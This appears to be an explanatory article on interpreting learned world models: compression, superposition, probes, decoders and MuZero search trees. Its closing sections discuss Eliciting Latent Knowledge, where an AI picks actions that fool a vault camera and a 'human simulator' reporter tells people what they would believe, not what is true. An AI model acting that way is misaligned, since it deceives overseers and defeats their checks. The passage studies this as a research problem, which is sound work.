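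Predictable facts aren't always useful. The light in the delivery robot's corridor never changes during a trip, so a joint-embedding model can predict it perfectly, and training encourages the model to keep it. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of prediction losses in general in *Representation World Model*, and instead train latent states so that another network can infer which actions lead from one state to the next.

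Video generators such as Google DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos predict future frames, so they have to model textures and lighting as well as objects, but they may drop facts that never appear on screen. If two parcels look identical and only one is urgent, a model can predict the video perfectly without recording which one is urgent. In a survey, Kim states the general principle that a latent state can be sufficient for predicting observations but insufficient for choosing actions.

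| Design | Trained to predict | Has a reason to keep | May drop | Use in planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | reward, value, search results | whatever affects reward or the choice of action | everything else, including visible objects | tree search over latent states |
| DreamerV3 | observation, reward, end of episode, next latent state | large visible features and whatever affects reward | small visual details | trains a policy on imagined rollouts |
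| TD-MPC2 | next latent state, reward, value | whatever affects reward or value | everything else, including visible objects | samples and scores action sequences |
| LeWorldModel | next latent state | predictable features that vary between images | unpredictable details, and facts that matter only to reward | looks for actions that lead close to a goal image's latent state |
| V-JEPA 2 | latent states of missing video | predictable features, such as motion | unpredictable details, and facts that matter only to reward | same as LeWorldModel, after training on robot video |
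| Video generators | future frames | appearance, including texture and lighting | facts that never show on screen | generates the outcome of each candidate plan |

### Planning with 128 bits per image

Planning by generating images is slow. In *Planning in 8 Tokens*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested a navigation model that represents each image as 784 tokens, which are small units of code. The model took 179 seconds to choose a single route on one graphics processor. They then built CompACT, an encoder that reduces each image to 8 tokens of about 16 bits each, or about 128 bits in total. An uncompressed 224 × 224 colour image takes up about 1.2 million bits, more than 9,000 times as many.

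CompACT starts with DINOv3, an existing vision network whose features describe objects and layout better than fine texture. A second network condenses these features into the tokens. A decoder can turn the tokens back into a realistic picture, but it has to generate plausible textures and lighting because the tokens don't record them.

The robot receives an image of its destination. To plan, the program considers 80 straight routes, each lasting two seconds and divided into eight steps. It predicts each route three times, because the predictions are partly random, and compares the final predicted images with the destination image. This takes 80 × 8 × 3 = 1,920 runs of the world model, so the number of tokens per image greatly affects the amount of computation.

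With 8 tokens, planning took 4.8 seconds, but the route error was 9% larger than with 784 tokens on RECON and 31% larger on SCAND, two collections of recorded robot journeys. On both, 8 CompACT tokens gave better routes than 64 tokens from FlexTok, an encoder designed for realistic image generation, so accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of tokens. When Kim and colleagues allowed DINOv3 to change while they trained CompACT to reconstruct images, the error of the 16-token version on RECON rose by 11%. They suggest that this training shifted DINOv3's features towards visual detail and away from objects and layout.

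In principle, a planner could need far less than 128 bits. The supplement to *Planning in 8 Tokens* proves that if every image has a single best action, a code sufficient for choosing it needs to carry only as much information as the choice itself. The proof uses an encoder that outputs the best action. For the delivery robot, which has three actions, this code would need at most 1.6 bits on average. An inspector could read the robot's next action from the code, but would learn about the door or the person only what that action implied. The code would also be useless for a new goal or for predicting the result of a different action, so a world model has to keep more than this minimum.

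## Why compression makes a world model harder to read

Even if training leads the delivery robot's model to record in its latent state whether someone is in the corridor, an inspector may be unable to find that information. This can happen for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy, and some of them also apply to models that compress nothing.

### Arbitrary coordinates

A point moves along a line at a steady speed. A model that stores its position x and velocity v can predict the next step with two rules:

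x′ = x + v, v′ = v

Another model stores u = x + v and w = x − v, and uses these rules:

u′ = 1.5u − 0.5w, w′ = 0.5u + 0.5w

If the point is at 3 and moves 1 unit per step, the x–v model holds (3, 1) and predicts (4, 1). The u–w model holds (4, 2) and predicts (5, 3), which encodes the same state. The two models will always make equivalent predictions, but in the u–w model the position is the average of u and w. An inspector could easily mistake either u or w for the position, because both rise by 1 at every step, as the position does.

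Any model with linear rules can be rewritten in countless equivalent ways. If the latent state z changes as z′ = Az, and M is any matrix that mixes the numbers in z reversibly, then y = Mz changes as y′ = MAM⁻¹y. For a latent state of 100 numbers, M has 10,000 entries to choose. Neural networks have even more freedom, because the mixing doesn't have to be linear as long as the later networks can undo it. MuZero's loss scores only the predicted rewards, values and policies, so two latent codes that produce the same predictions get the same score for them.

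LeWorldModel's loss depends on the latent states themselves, but it doesn't determine their axes, because rotating all the states together changes neither the prediction error nor how well they fit the bell-shaped distribution that the loss favours. The network's architecture and the training algorithm may favour some axes, but nothing in the loss makes those axes correspond to position or velocity.

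This problem arises because nobody assigned meanings to the numbers. Compression doesn't cause it, since the u–w model uses as many numbers as the x–v model. The problem is comparatively easy to solve when the inspector knows what to look for. An inspector who wants x can fit a formula for it in terms of u and w, using some examples with known positions.

### Shared units

Suppose a robot works in a building with eight rooms. Its model could have eight units, one for each room, and turn on the unit for the room the robot is in. An inspector would have to label each unit only once. The model could instead number the rooms from 000 to 111 and store the number in three bits. If the kitchen is 101, each bit has the same value in the kitchen as in three other rooms, so no single bit means "kitchen".

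The numbering determines whether the bits mean anything else. If the building has two floors, each with four rooms in a square, the three bits could stand for upstairs, east and north. But of the 8! = 40,320 ways to number the rooms, all with equally short codes, only 48 give the bits these meanings. There are 48 because the three properties can come in any order and each can use 0 and 1 either way round.

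Short codes also make uncertainty harder to read. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in room 000 or room 111, and the model averages the two codes. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is also the average of 001 and 110. If the model had eight units, one for each room, the units for the two possible rooms would each be 0.5.

### Superposition

Many researchers think that trained networks share units in a related way, called superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the situation, such as "a cup is at the edge of the table", that the layer represents as a direction in the space of its possible states.

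*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one number. A household robot's model could add 1 to the number when a cup is at the edge of the table and subtract 1 when a child is nearby. Suppose each happens 1% of the time, independently of the other. A decoder that reads a positive number as "cup" and a negative one as "child" captures 99% of the variation in each fact. The best linear decoder captures only 50%, however rare the two facts are, so an inspector who tries only linear decoders might conclude that the model hardly represents the child. Once in 10,000 times, the cup is at the edge while the child is nearby, and the number is zero, just as it is when the cup is safe and there is no child, so no decoder can tell these two situations apart.

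With more numbers, features can overlap partially instead of cancelling completely. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in two dimensions, which point towards the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, reading either gives 1.31. The extra 0.31 is interference from the neighbour, and it does little harm as long as few features are present at once. This makes superposition an efficient way to store rare facts. Shi and colleagues explain that if the number of features present at once is fixed, the number that a single linear decoder can read grows exponentially with the width of the layer.

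It is still uncertain how much of this happens in real networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites small artificial networks that clearly show superposition, so training can produce it. For language models, the evidence is less direct. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open models, which have to represent more than 50,000 tokens (words and parts of words) with at most a few thousand numbers. They found that the tokens' directions overlap strongly. In their toy model of superposition, the loss is inversely proportional to the layer's width, and the language models came close to this, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 instead of 1. But this analysis treats tokens as the features and covers only the part of the network that produces the output. Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure the layers in between, where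 an inspector would look for plans and predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

Researchers often treat neurons that respond to several unrelated things as a sign of superposition, but an arbitrary choice of coordinates can also produce them. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating the code by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features still don't overlap and no information is lost. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

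There is even less evidence about world models that agents use for planning. None of the studies outside language that Shi and colleagues list examines such an agent. In one of them, Yıldırım studied a network that forecasts time series and concluded that it didn't need superposition to forecast well. Anyone inspecting a planning agent should therefore test for superposition rather than assume it.

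### Codes that look like noise

Compression saves space by removing regularities, which are usually where people start when they try to decipher an unknown record. In an uncompressed video, for example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and each frame resembles the one before, so even someone who has never seen a camera could tell that the numbers aren't random.

For example, suppose a robot records once a second whether a door is closed (0) or open (1). On each trip the door starts closed and opens once in the first 64 seconds. If it opens after 37 seconds, the record is 37 zeros followed by 27 ones. An observer who knows nothing about doors can see that something switched once and stayed that way. But the number 37 contains the same information and takes only six bits in binary (100101). If all 64 opening times are equally common, the codes from many trips look exactly like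 coin tosses, because each bit is on half the time and knowing five of the bits doesn't help predict the sixth.

Compression also makes errors harder to spot. A stray 1 among the zeros of the full record is obviously a mistake. In the short code, changing the first bit turns 37 into 5, which is a normal opening time.

NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, apply this idea to neural networks that may be planning internally. They expect compression to make a network's candidate plans harder to detect, because a more compressed representation should "lose structural correlations which might distinguish it from noise". They infer this from how compression works and don't test it experimentally.

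Learned world models probably don't reach this extreme. The latent state at one step has to help predict the next, so a sequence of latent states keeps some order over time. DreamerV3 is also trained to make its latent states easier to predict. The inspector can also compare latent states with data from outside the model. For example, someone with the six-bit codes and videos of the door could work out the code within a few hundred trips. The loss of regularities matters most when the inspector doesn't know which facts to compare the code with.

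### Categories without names

The methods that solve the other problems depend on the inspector having the right concept in mind. An inspector can search a latent state for "the door is closed", but the model may group situations differently.

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes finds a trolley blocking an open door. The arm movement that presses the door button also pushes the trolley aside, and the robot loses 1 point for it in either case. Driving at the closed door or at the trolley earns nothing. Since "door closed" and "door open but blocked" now lead to the same rewards, a value-equivalent model can merge them. An inspector who looks for a closed door will find a latent state that also appears when the door is open. In this small example, a person can describe the merged category as "one arm movement from a clear doorway". With thousands of situations and many possible actions, there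 may be no short description.

Human experts also develop categories that beginners lack. NicholasKees and janus mention research on chess masters, who remember real positions well because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units, but lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Some concepts chess players use leave out the exact squares. In a pin, for instance, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it, and this can happen almost anywhere on the board. Chess players have a word for pins because they talk to one another about them, but a program can use other patterns without naming them.

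Shi and colleagues describe one possible case in a network that simulates fluids and other continuous materials. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald extracted more than 20,000 features from one of its layers and found that they did not match the standard ways physicists break down such flows. The network may have its own concepts, but the mismatch could also come from the extraction method, since such methods can split one concept into several features or merge several into one.

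### A trade-off between size and readability

In some cases, the smallest model is provably hard to read. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) looks for efficient simulated worlds for testing agents. It defines an interface as the probability of every sequence of outcomes given every sequence of actions, and a world model as an interface plus hidden states that could produce it. The current state and action must determine the probabilities of the next outcome, and future actions must not affect past states. Many world models can have the same interface, and an agent can't use its actions and outcomes to distinguish between them.

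One way to shrink a world model is to merge states that behave identically. Two states can be merged if, for every action, they have the same outcome probabilities and the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. Rosas and colleagues show that some redundancy can remain after merging, because one state's predictions may be a weighted sum of the predictions of several others.

For example, suppose a box has two lamps and four buttons, which set the lamps to off–off, on–off, on–on or off–on. A robot can look at either lamp, but looking at one then switches both off, so the robot never learns how both were set. The natural model has four states, one for each setting, and no two of them can merge.

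An ordinary model needs more than three states. Each state gives a probability that the first lamp is on and a probability that the second is on, and these are the coordinates of a point in a square. The buttons have to produce all four corners of the square. A model with three states can only produce averages of three points, which form a triangle, and no triangle inside a square contains all four corners.

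But three states are enough if the model can use negative "probabilities". It can leave out the off–on state and represent that setting as

off–on = (off–off) + (on–on) − (on–off)

The weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1, as probabilities should. The chance that the first lamp is on is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the chance for the second is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. These and all the model's other predictions about what the robot will see are correct. However, the model now gives the on–off state a probability of −1. An inspector can't say which state the box is in, and a program can't simulate the box by picking a state at random and following it.

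Rosas and colleagues give general results of this kind for models with finitely many states. They count how many independent sets of predictions the states provide, which is three for the box. If this count equals the number of states, no ordinary model can be smaller. If the count is lower than the number of states and negative weights are allowed, a linear transformation can always produce a smaller model with the same interface. Efficient algorithms can perform this reduction, but the researchers know of no general method for finding the smallest ordinary model.

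These results concern models that reproduce an interface exactly, and "interpretable" here mainly means having states that one can sample and follow. The results don't show that neural networks learn such codes, but a network could store the box in this form because its activations can be negative.

### Whether different learners find the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a more hopeful view. According to this hypothesis, the structure of the world makes some concepts more useful than others, so different learners should converge on them. A balloon contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few quantities such as pressure and temperature summarise almost everything about them that affects the world outside the balloon. Any agent that has to predict when balloons burst, whether a person or a neural network, would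 benefit from a concept of pressure. If this is true in general, the most useful compressed representations should consist largely of concepts that people already have or could easily learn.

A theorem by Rosas and colleagues supports part of this. It applies to world models whose states contain only information available from past actions and outcomes. If such a model reproduces the interface, merging its equivalent states always gives the same minimal model, whichever model you start with. For the lamp box, the minimal model has the four natural states. It has one more state than the model with negative weights but is easy to read.

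The theorem applies to learners that have the same interface and predict all of it perfectly. People and robots have different senses and bodies, so they have different interfaces. MuZero has to predict only what matters for reward and choosing actions, so it can merge states that the minimal model would keep apart. A learner with limited memory may also have to simplify in its own way.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the structure of the data makes networks more alike. Shi and colleagues describe tests by Stevinson and colleagues on small networks trained independently on artificial data. They made inputs that fooled one network and tried them on another. When the data left the networks free to arrange their features in many ways, these inputs fooled the second network 5% of the time. This rose to 98% as correlations in the data restricted the arrangement. The networks had become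 similar to each other, but the experiment doesn't show that their concepts resemble human ones.

Common similarity measures can also make networks look more different than they are. If two networks represent exactly the same features but arrange them differently, these measures may rate them as less alike than two networks that share only some features. Apparent differences between networks are therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

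If the hypothesis is correct, it resolves the worry about categories without names. It also helps with codes that look like noise, because an inspector who can guess the concepts knows what to compare the code with. It doesn't help with arbitrary coordinates or shared units, because two models could both represent pressure, one as a single number and the other as a combination of a hundred numbers.

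### When a shorter model is clearer

Compression can also make a model easier to understand. A page of equations about planetary motion is shorter and clearer than a table of every planet's position on every night. In an example from Rosas and colleagues, a robot can shuffle a deck of cards or move the top card to the back, and it sees only the colour of the top card. A model that tracks the exact order of 13 cards needs 13! states, or about 6 billion. Rosas and colleagues replace it with one that counts the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes about 13² = 169 states. (This works for one pass through the deck. After that the colours repeat in the same order, so a complete model would have to remember that order, which still takes fewer than 17,000 states.) The smaller model shows directly what the robot could know about the deck, without the billions of distinctions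 that the robot could never make.

Whether compression makes a model easier to read depends partly on whether it shortens the codes or the rules. All the three-bit codes for the eight rooms are the same length, but some allow shorter rules than others. If one bit means "upstairs", the rule for climbing the stairs is to turn that bit on and leave the others unchanged. In a scrambled code, the model may need a separate rule for each downstairs room. Training that favours simple rules could therefore favour the 48 readable codes, whereas only limiting the number of bits would not.

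This answers the problem of shared units well when simple rules make the units match real properties. It partly answers the worry about unfamiliar categories, since a person may be able to learn a few new concepts. It doesn't settle what the coordinates mean, and it doesn't help with codes that look like noise, which result directly from making a record as short as possible. The lamp box also shows that the smallest model isn't always the clearest.

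### Labels that give false comfort

Wentworth also questions whether neural networks are harder to interpret than the models they are usually compared with. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he discusses a well-known diagram of cause and effect. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The words make the diagram seem easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them, so replacing them with random strings would leave every calculation the same. A similar diagram could describe how the season affects someone's sleep through room temperature and exercise.

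Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, and a label doesn't establish that connection. Suppose a programmer gives the delivery robot a variable called "person_in_corridor" and connects it to a motion sensor. If the sensor also reacts to a moving curtain, the variable doesn't mean what its name suggests, and an inspector who trusts the name won't notice. Wentworth suggests that with an unlabelled network, we at least know that we don't understand what its parts represent.

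Commenters on the post accepted much of this but objected to the comparison. One argued that a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but that if both have billions, neither can be read without new methods. Another argued that a hand-built probabilistic model limits the kinds of calculation it can perform, so an inspector has less to check. Its builder knows from the start which method of probabilistic inference it uses, whereas discovering that a neural network was using a particular method would be major progress. A further reply was that some very large hand-written models, such as the Unity game engine, are both useful and understandable, although no one person may understand every part.

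Wentworth's argument shows that a hand-built model can also have arbitrary coordinates, hidden behind familiar names, and that its labels need testing. It doesn't make a learned model any easier to read. Labels are easy to test in a chess program. If the programmer had swapped the names of the bishops and knights, the program's moves would quickly reveal the mistake, because everyone knows how those pieces move. For a robot's model of a building, an inspector would have to compare the labelled variable with what is in the corridor, just as they would for an unlabelled number in a neural network.

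## Decoding predicted states and search trees

An inspector can test whether a latent state records the person in the corridor by collecting latent states from many moments when they already know whether someone was there. They then train a second network, called a probe, to predict this one fact from the latent state. A decoder instead outputs a whole observation, such as the camera image. Probes are easier to score, but each one covers only a fact the inspector thought to ask about. A decoder doesn't require the inspector to choose facts in advance, but someone has to interpret its output.

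### How to train a probe

The simplest probe is linear. It predicts a number y from the latent state z as

ŷ = w · z + b

Training picks the weights w and the constant b that give the smallest squared errors on a set of examples. The inspector then scores the probe on examples left out of training, often with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of y. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A probe can also do worse than that and get a negative score.

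Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained probes on two world models that had learned Atari games from screen images. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. The correct answers came from the game's memory, which stores the score and the positions of objects. For Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, the linear probes had these R² scores at the best layer of each model:

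| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

The last two rows are controls for the first two. The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are almost no evidence about the world models, because a linear probe can read both straight from the screen. The result for the ball is more informative, since probes on raw pixels and on an untrained network both fail to find it. As a third control, Zhang shuffled the correct answers to check that the probes couldn't score well just by memorising examples. But even the result for the ball is little evidence of prediction, because the part of IRIS that compresses the current image already gives an R² of 0.83 for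 the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts the future raises this only to 0.85.

A linear probe can't do much computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the model must already hold the fact in a simple form. But the fact may be there even if a linear probe can't find it. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, but a small neural network scored 0.91. However, a more powerful probe may compute the fact itself. If a latent state were just a copy of the camera image, a large enough network could learn to spot people in it, even though the world model had done nothing to identify them.

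The inspector also has to choose when to train the probe or decoder. Training it afterwards, with the world model frozen, leaves the agent unchanged. Training a decoder together with the agent tends to give clearer pictures, because reducing the decoder's errors trains the model to keep visible details in its latent states. But this produces a different agent from the one that would have existed without the decoder.

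### A decoder for MuZero

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder together with MuZero on five games: 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. (In Gomoku, two players take turns placing stones on a board, here 15×15, and the first to get five in a row wins.) They added two terms to MuZero's usual loss:

L = L_MuZero + λ_d Σₖ ℓᵈ(oₜ₊ₖ, ôₖ) + λ_c Σₖ ℓᶜ(sₜ₊ₖ, sₖ)

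Here sₖ is the latent state after k imagined steps, and ôₖ is the decoder's reconstruction of the observation from that state. The first new term compares ôₖ with oₜ₊ₖ, the game's actual observation, for k from 0 to 5. The second compares sₖ with sₜ₊ₖ, the latent state that MuZero computes from the actual observation. The constants λ_d and λ_c weight the two terms. Guei and colleagues set them to 1 and 0 in the board games, and to 25 and 1 in the Atari games, where observations are harder to reconstruct.

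They also trained each agent without a decoder, for comparison:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (points) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (points) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (points) | 19.65 | 20.07 |

A lead of 89 Elo points means winning about 63% of games, but it's weak evidence that the decoder helps. When Guei and colleagues tried other values of λ_d and λ_c in Go, the rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend. They conclude that the decoder has little overall effect on play, which seems reasonable. But the latent states may still differ with and without it, so someone inspecting an existing MuZero agent can't assume that what they see in a copy retrained with the decoder is also true of the original.

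The decoder reproduced Go and Gomoku positions well when they resembled those from late in training. Imagined boards stayed readable for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, the decoder had trouble even with the current screen, leaving out the ball in Breakout and blurring the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. Longer rollouts made the pictures worse. Guei and colleagues also rolled the model forward from the start of a game through all the moves actually played. In the board games, the decoded positions still roughly followed the real ones. In the Atari games, they did so only in rollouts of five steps, the length used in training.

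The ball is probably missing at least partly because of the decoder. MuZero gets information about the screen only through its latent state, and an agent could hardly average 359 points in Breakout without tracking the ball. The decoder can omit the ball, like the distant person in the corridor, with little increase in its error. Something missing from a decoded picture may therefore still be in the latent state.

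The decoder did worse on positions from early in training, which the finished agent rarely encounters. It drew blurry stones where there were none and left out bricks, ghosts, and Pong's ball. This makes it less useful for safety work, because unusual situations are often the ones an inspector most needs to understand.

### Inside a Gomoku search tree

Guei and colleagues decoded the latent states in a MuZero search tree for Gomoku into pictures and compared each with the true board. The pictures matched the boards in branches where the imagined moves were legal. An observer could follow these branches much as they could follow AlphaZero's tree.

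The tree also contained impossible positions, because MuZero, unlike AlphaZero, does not use the game's rules to exclude them from its search. In one branch, it placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, the search continued after Black had won, and White then also completed five in a row. The decoder's pictures of these positions were blurry. This may be because the positions were unlike those the model was trained on, but it may also be because the decoder had no real observations of impossible positions to learn from.

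The value continued to favour Black despite White's late five in a row. To test this more widely, Guei and colleagues took 500 games and rolled the model forward 100 steps past the end of each. The values still matched the result for about 10 steps. The latent state apparently kept a record of who had won after the board had stopped making sense. Anyone who dismissed these branches because their pictures were blurry would miss that they were still giving the search correct information.

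Such positions become more common as the game nears its end and as the search grows, because fewer legal moves remain to explore. They were easy to recognise here because the rules of Gomoku are known. In a household robot's search tree, there would be no true state to compare with each decoded image.

### Why averaging helps, and when it stops helping

MuZero plays well even though its predictions get worse with depth. Guei and colleagues attribute this to the search scoring each move by averaging the values from all the rounds that passed through it. For example, if a move is really worth 0.40 and four rounds return 0.60, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, every estimate is wrong by at least 0.10, but their average is 0.40.

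In general, if the true value is μ and round i has an error δᵢ, the average of n rounds is

μ + (δ₁ + … + δₙ) / n

Deeper rounds tend to have larger errors, but the average error can still shrink if some estimates are too high and others too low. If the average error shrinks to zero, the standard proof that this kind of search eventually finds the best move applies.

To test whether errors cancel, Guei and colleagues averaged the values along imagined sequences of 15 and 30 steps, about the average depths of the board-game trees after 400 and 10,000 rounds, and compared the results with MuZero's values for the real positions. In Go, averaging reduced the error substantially. In Gomoku the errors levelled off, and in Pong averaging made no difference because the values were consistently too high or too low by a limited amount. Such an error is harmful when it makes a bad move look better than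 a good one, but not when it affects every move equally, since the best move still ranks first.

This explains how an inaccurate model can support good play, but it doesn't prove that MuZero's search will succeed. The assumption that errors cancel comes from the same measurements, which treat the network's own values for real positions as correct.

More search made the agents stronger in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where they already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of rounds. Guei and colleagues suggest that larger trees rely on longer rollouts, whose errors eventually mislead the search. This fits with the Atari rollouts being poor beyond five steps, but the researchers didn't measure the effect of averaging in Breakout or Ms. Pacman.

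### Video models, DreamerV3 and a shared toolkit

Physical facts can be harder to locate in a network than the position of a ball on an Atari screen. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. The probes were tested on pairs of videos, one of which showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, probes barely distinguished the possible videos from the impossible ones. Their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then fell again towards the output. The choice of layer therefore matters a great deal. If a robot plans with the encoder's final output, a probe in the middle layers may find information that reaches the planner only in a weaker form.

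Joseph and colleagues then used simulated videos of a ball moving at a known speed and direction. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the model. The information about direction was spread over dozens of dimensions. When the researchers tried to change the ball's direction by editing the latent state along a single probe's vector, the decoded direction was still more than 80° from their target. Editing along all the probe vectors in one layer brought it to within 0.5°. They measured success only by what probes decoded afterwards, so this doesn't show that the model would have predicted a different path for the ball. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) builds on this work with further interventions on VideoMAE.

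Another approach is to find the parts of a network that produce a behaviour without first decoding what they represent. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, looked for the smallest set of connections that DreamerV3 needs to store and use memories. Some of these circuits kept full performance on a task with 0.16% of the original parameters. Editing them changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. An inspector then has much less of the network to examine, but still has to work out what each remaining connection means.

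Researchers have mostly had to rewrite such tools for each type of world model. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey et al., 2026) presents WorldModelLens, a shared toolkit that can record a model's internal activity, edit it and replay a rollout to see what changes. It supports nine designs, including DreamerV3, IRIS and TD-MPC2, but not MuZero. Every design must be able to encode observations and predict the next state, but a decoder is optional. TD-MPC2 has none, so anyone inspecting its states would have to train one or use probes. The toolkit slows a model by about 12% when attached but idle, and makes it almost seven times slower when recording everything.

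Challagundla and colleagues have so far demonstrated the full toolkit only on I-JEPA, a counterpart of V-JEPA 2 for still images. They tested whether the parts of an image that received the most attention in the network were also the parts that most affected its predictions. In three of the four layers they examined, they found no reliable positive relationship. Attention maps are therefore a poor guide to what the model's predictions depend on.

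### Invented details and unused facts

A decoder has to output a complete picture even when the latent state doesn't determine one. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by drawing two half-bright balls. If a full-brightness pixel counts as 1 and each ball is one pixel, the error is 0.5 every time, whereas picking one side gives an average error of 1. The two faint balls show that the position is uncertain. A decoder trained to produce realistic images would draw one sharp ball and hide the uncertainty. If that decoder involves chance, an inspector can decode the same latent state several times and see which details change. Details that stay the same could still be guesses based on what usually appears in such scenes.

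With probes, the opposite problem is more common, where the latent state contains a fact that the agent doesn't use. For example, a probe might perfectly decode from DreamerV3's latent state whether the light is on in the delivery robot's corridor, even though the robot would act the same way in the dark.

An inspector can test whether a fact matters by editing the latent state and observing the effect. Zhang pushed IRIS's latent states along the directions found by the probes, and larger pushes changed the model's predictions more. This evidence is limited because Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way, and doesn't report the effect of equally large pushes in random directions.

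*Reading the Room* (2026) describes a more careful test on a small version of DreamerV3, using a probe for whether the model is confused. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · v)v

removes whatever the latent state h contains along v. The researchers compare the effects of their edits with a measured baseline for what could happen by chance. They also replace the part of h along v with the corresponding part of another real latent state, which avoids adding artificial values.

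For a planning agent, the most relevant effect of such an edit is a change in the chosen action. If the edit changes the action and random edits of the same size don't, the agent probably uses the information. If the action stays the same, the agent may ignore the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere, as the experiments on direction in video models suggest.

### When nobody knows the answer

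All these probes learned from examples with known answers. Researchers can read the answers from an Atari game's memory, or from a simulator's record of how fast a ball is moving. For the delivery robot, someone would have to record whether there was a person in the corridor, perhaps by watching the robot's camera footage. Suppose the model infers from a shadow that someone is standing behind a trolley, but the people labelling the footage miss the shadow and write "nobody there". A probe trained on their labels scores better if it learns to report only visible people, even when the latent state also records the hidden one.

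*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme form of this problem. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after various sequences of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond while making the camera show it still in place. Decoding the predicted video perfectly wouldn't reveal the theft, because the video still shows the diamond. The model had to take the tampering into account to predict the video, so the information people need is elsewhere in the latent state.

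Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on these cases. A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's own representation of the world. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for example, the translator can look up where the diamond is and answer "inside the vault". A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video. Asked whether the camera shows what is really happening, they would answer:

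| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has touched the camera | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone has obviously tampered with it | no | no | yes |
| Someone has tampered with it undetectably | no | yes | no |

The two reporters have the same loss, so the training data don't favor the honest one. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues argue that we can't tell which kind of reporter we have from a good score on questions people can answer. They don't claim that training would necessarily produce a human simulator.

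### Attempts to get honest answers

One entry in a contest on this problem proposed detecting human simulators by what they compute. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator has to contain something like a model of human reasoning, so one could train another network to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity. If the predictions are accurate, the reporter is suspect. One difficulty is that people are often right, so an honest reporter's activity would also help predict what they believe.

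Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no training method whose feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they can only reward answers about it that look right given the reports. An agent that aims for such answers does as well in training as an honest one. The theorem doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, or rule out methods that favour honest agents for reasons other than their answers, such as how they compute those answers.

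Other researchers try to make honest answers more likely without guaranteeing them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model generalizing to an evaluator it was never trained under. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that train language models on easy questions or without any correct answers. To make the tests more realistic, it included features that stood out more than truth, unequal numbers of true and false examples, and questions without a definite answer. No method did reliably well on any of these, and combining methods helped only partly.

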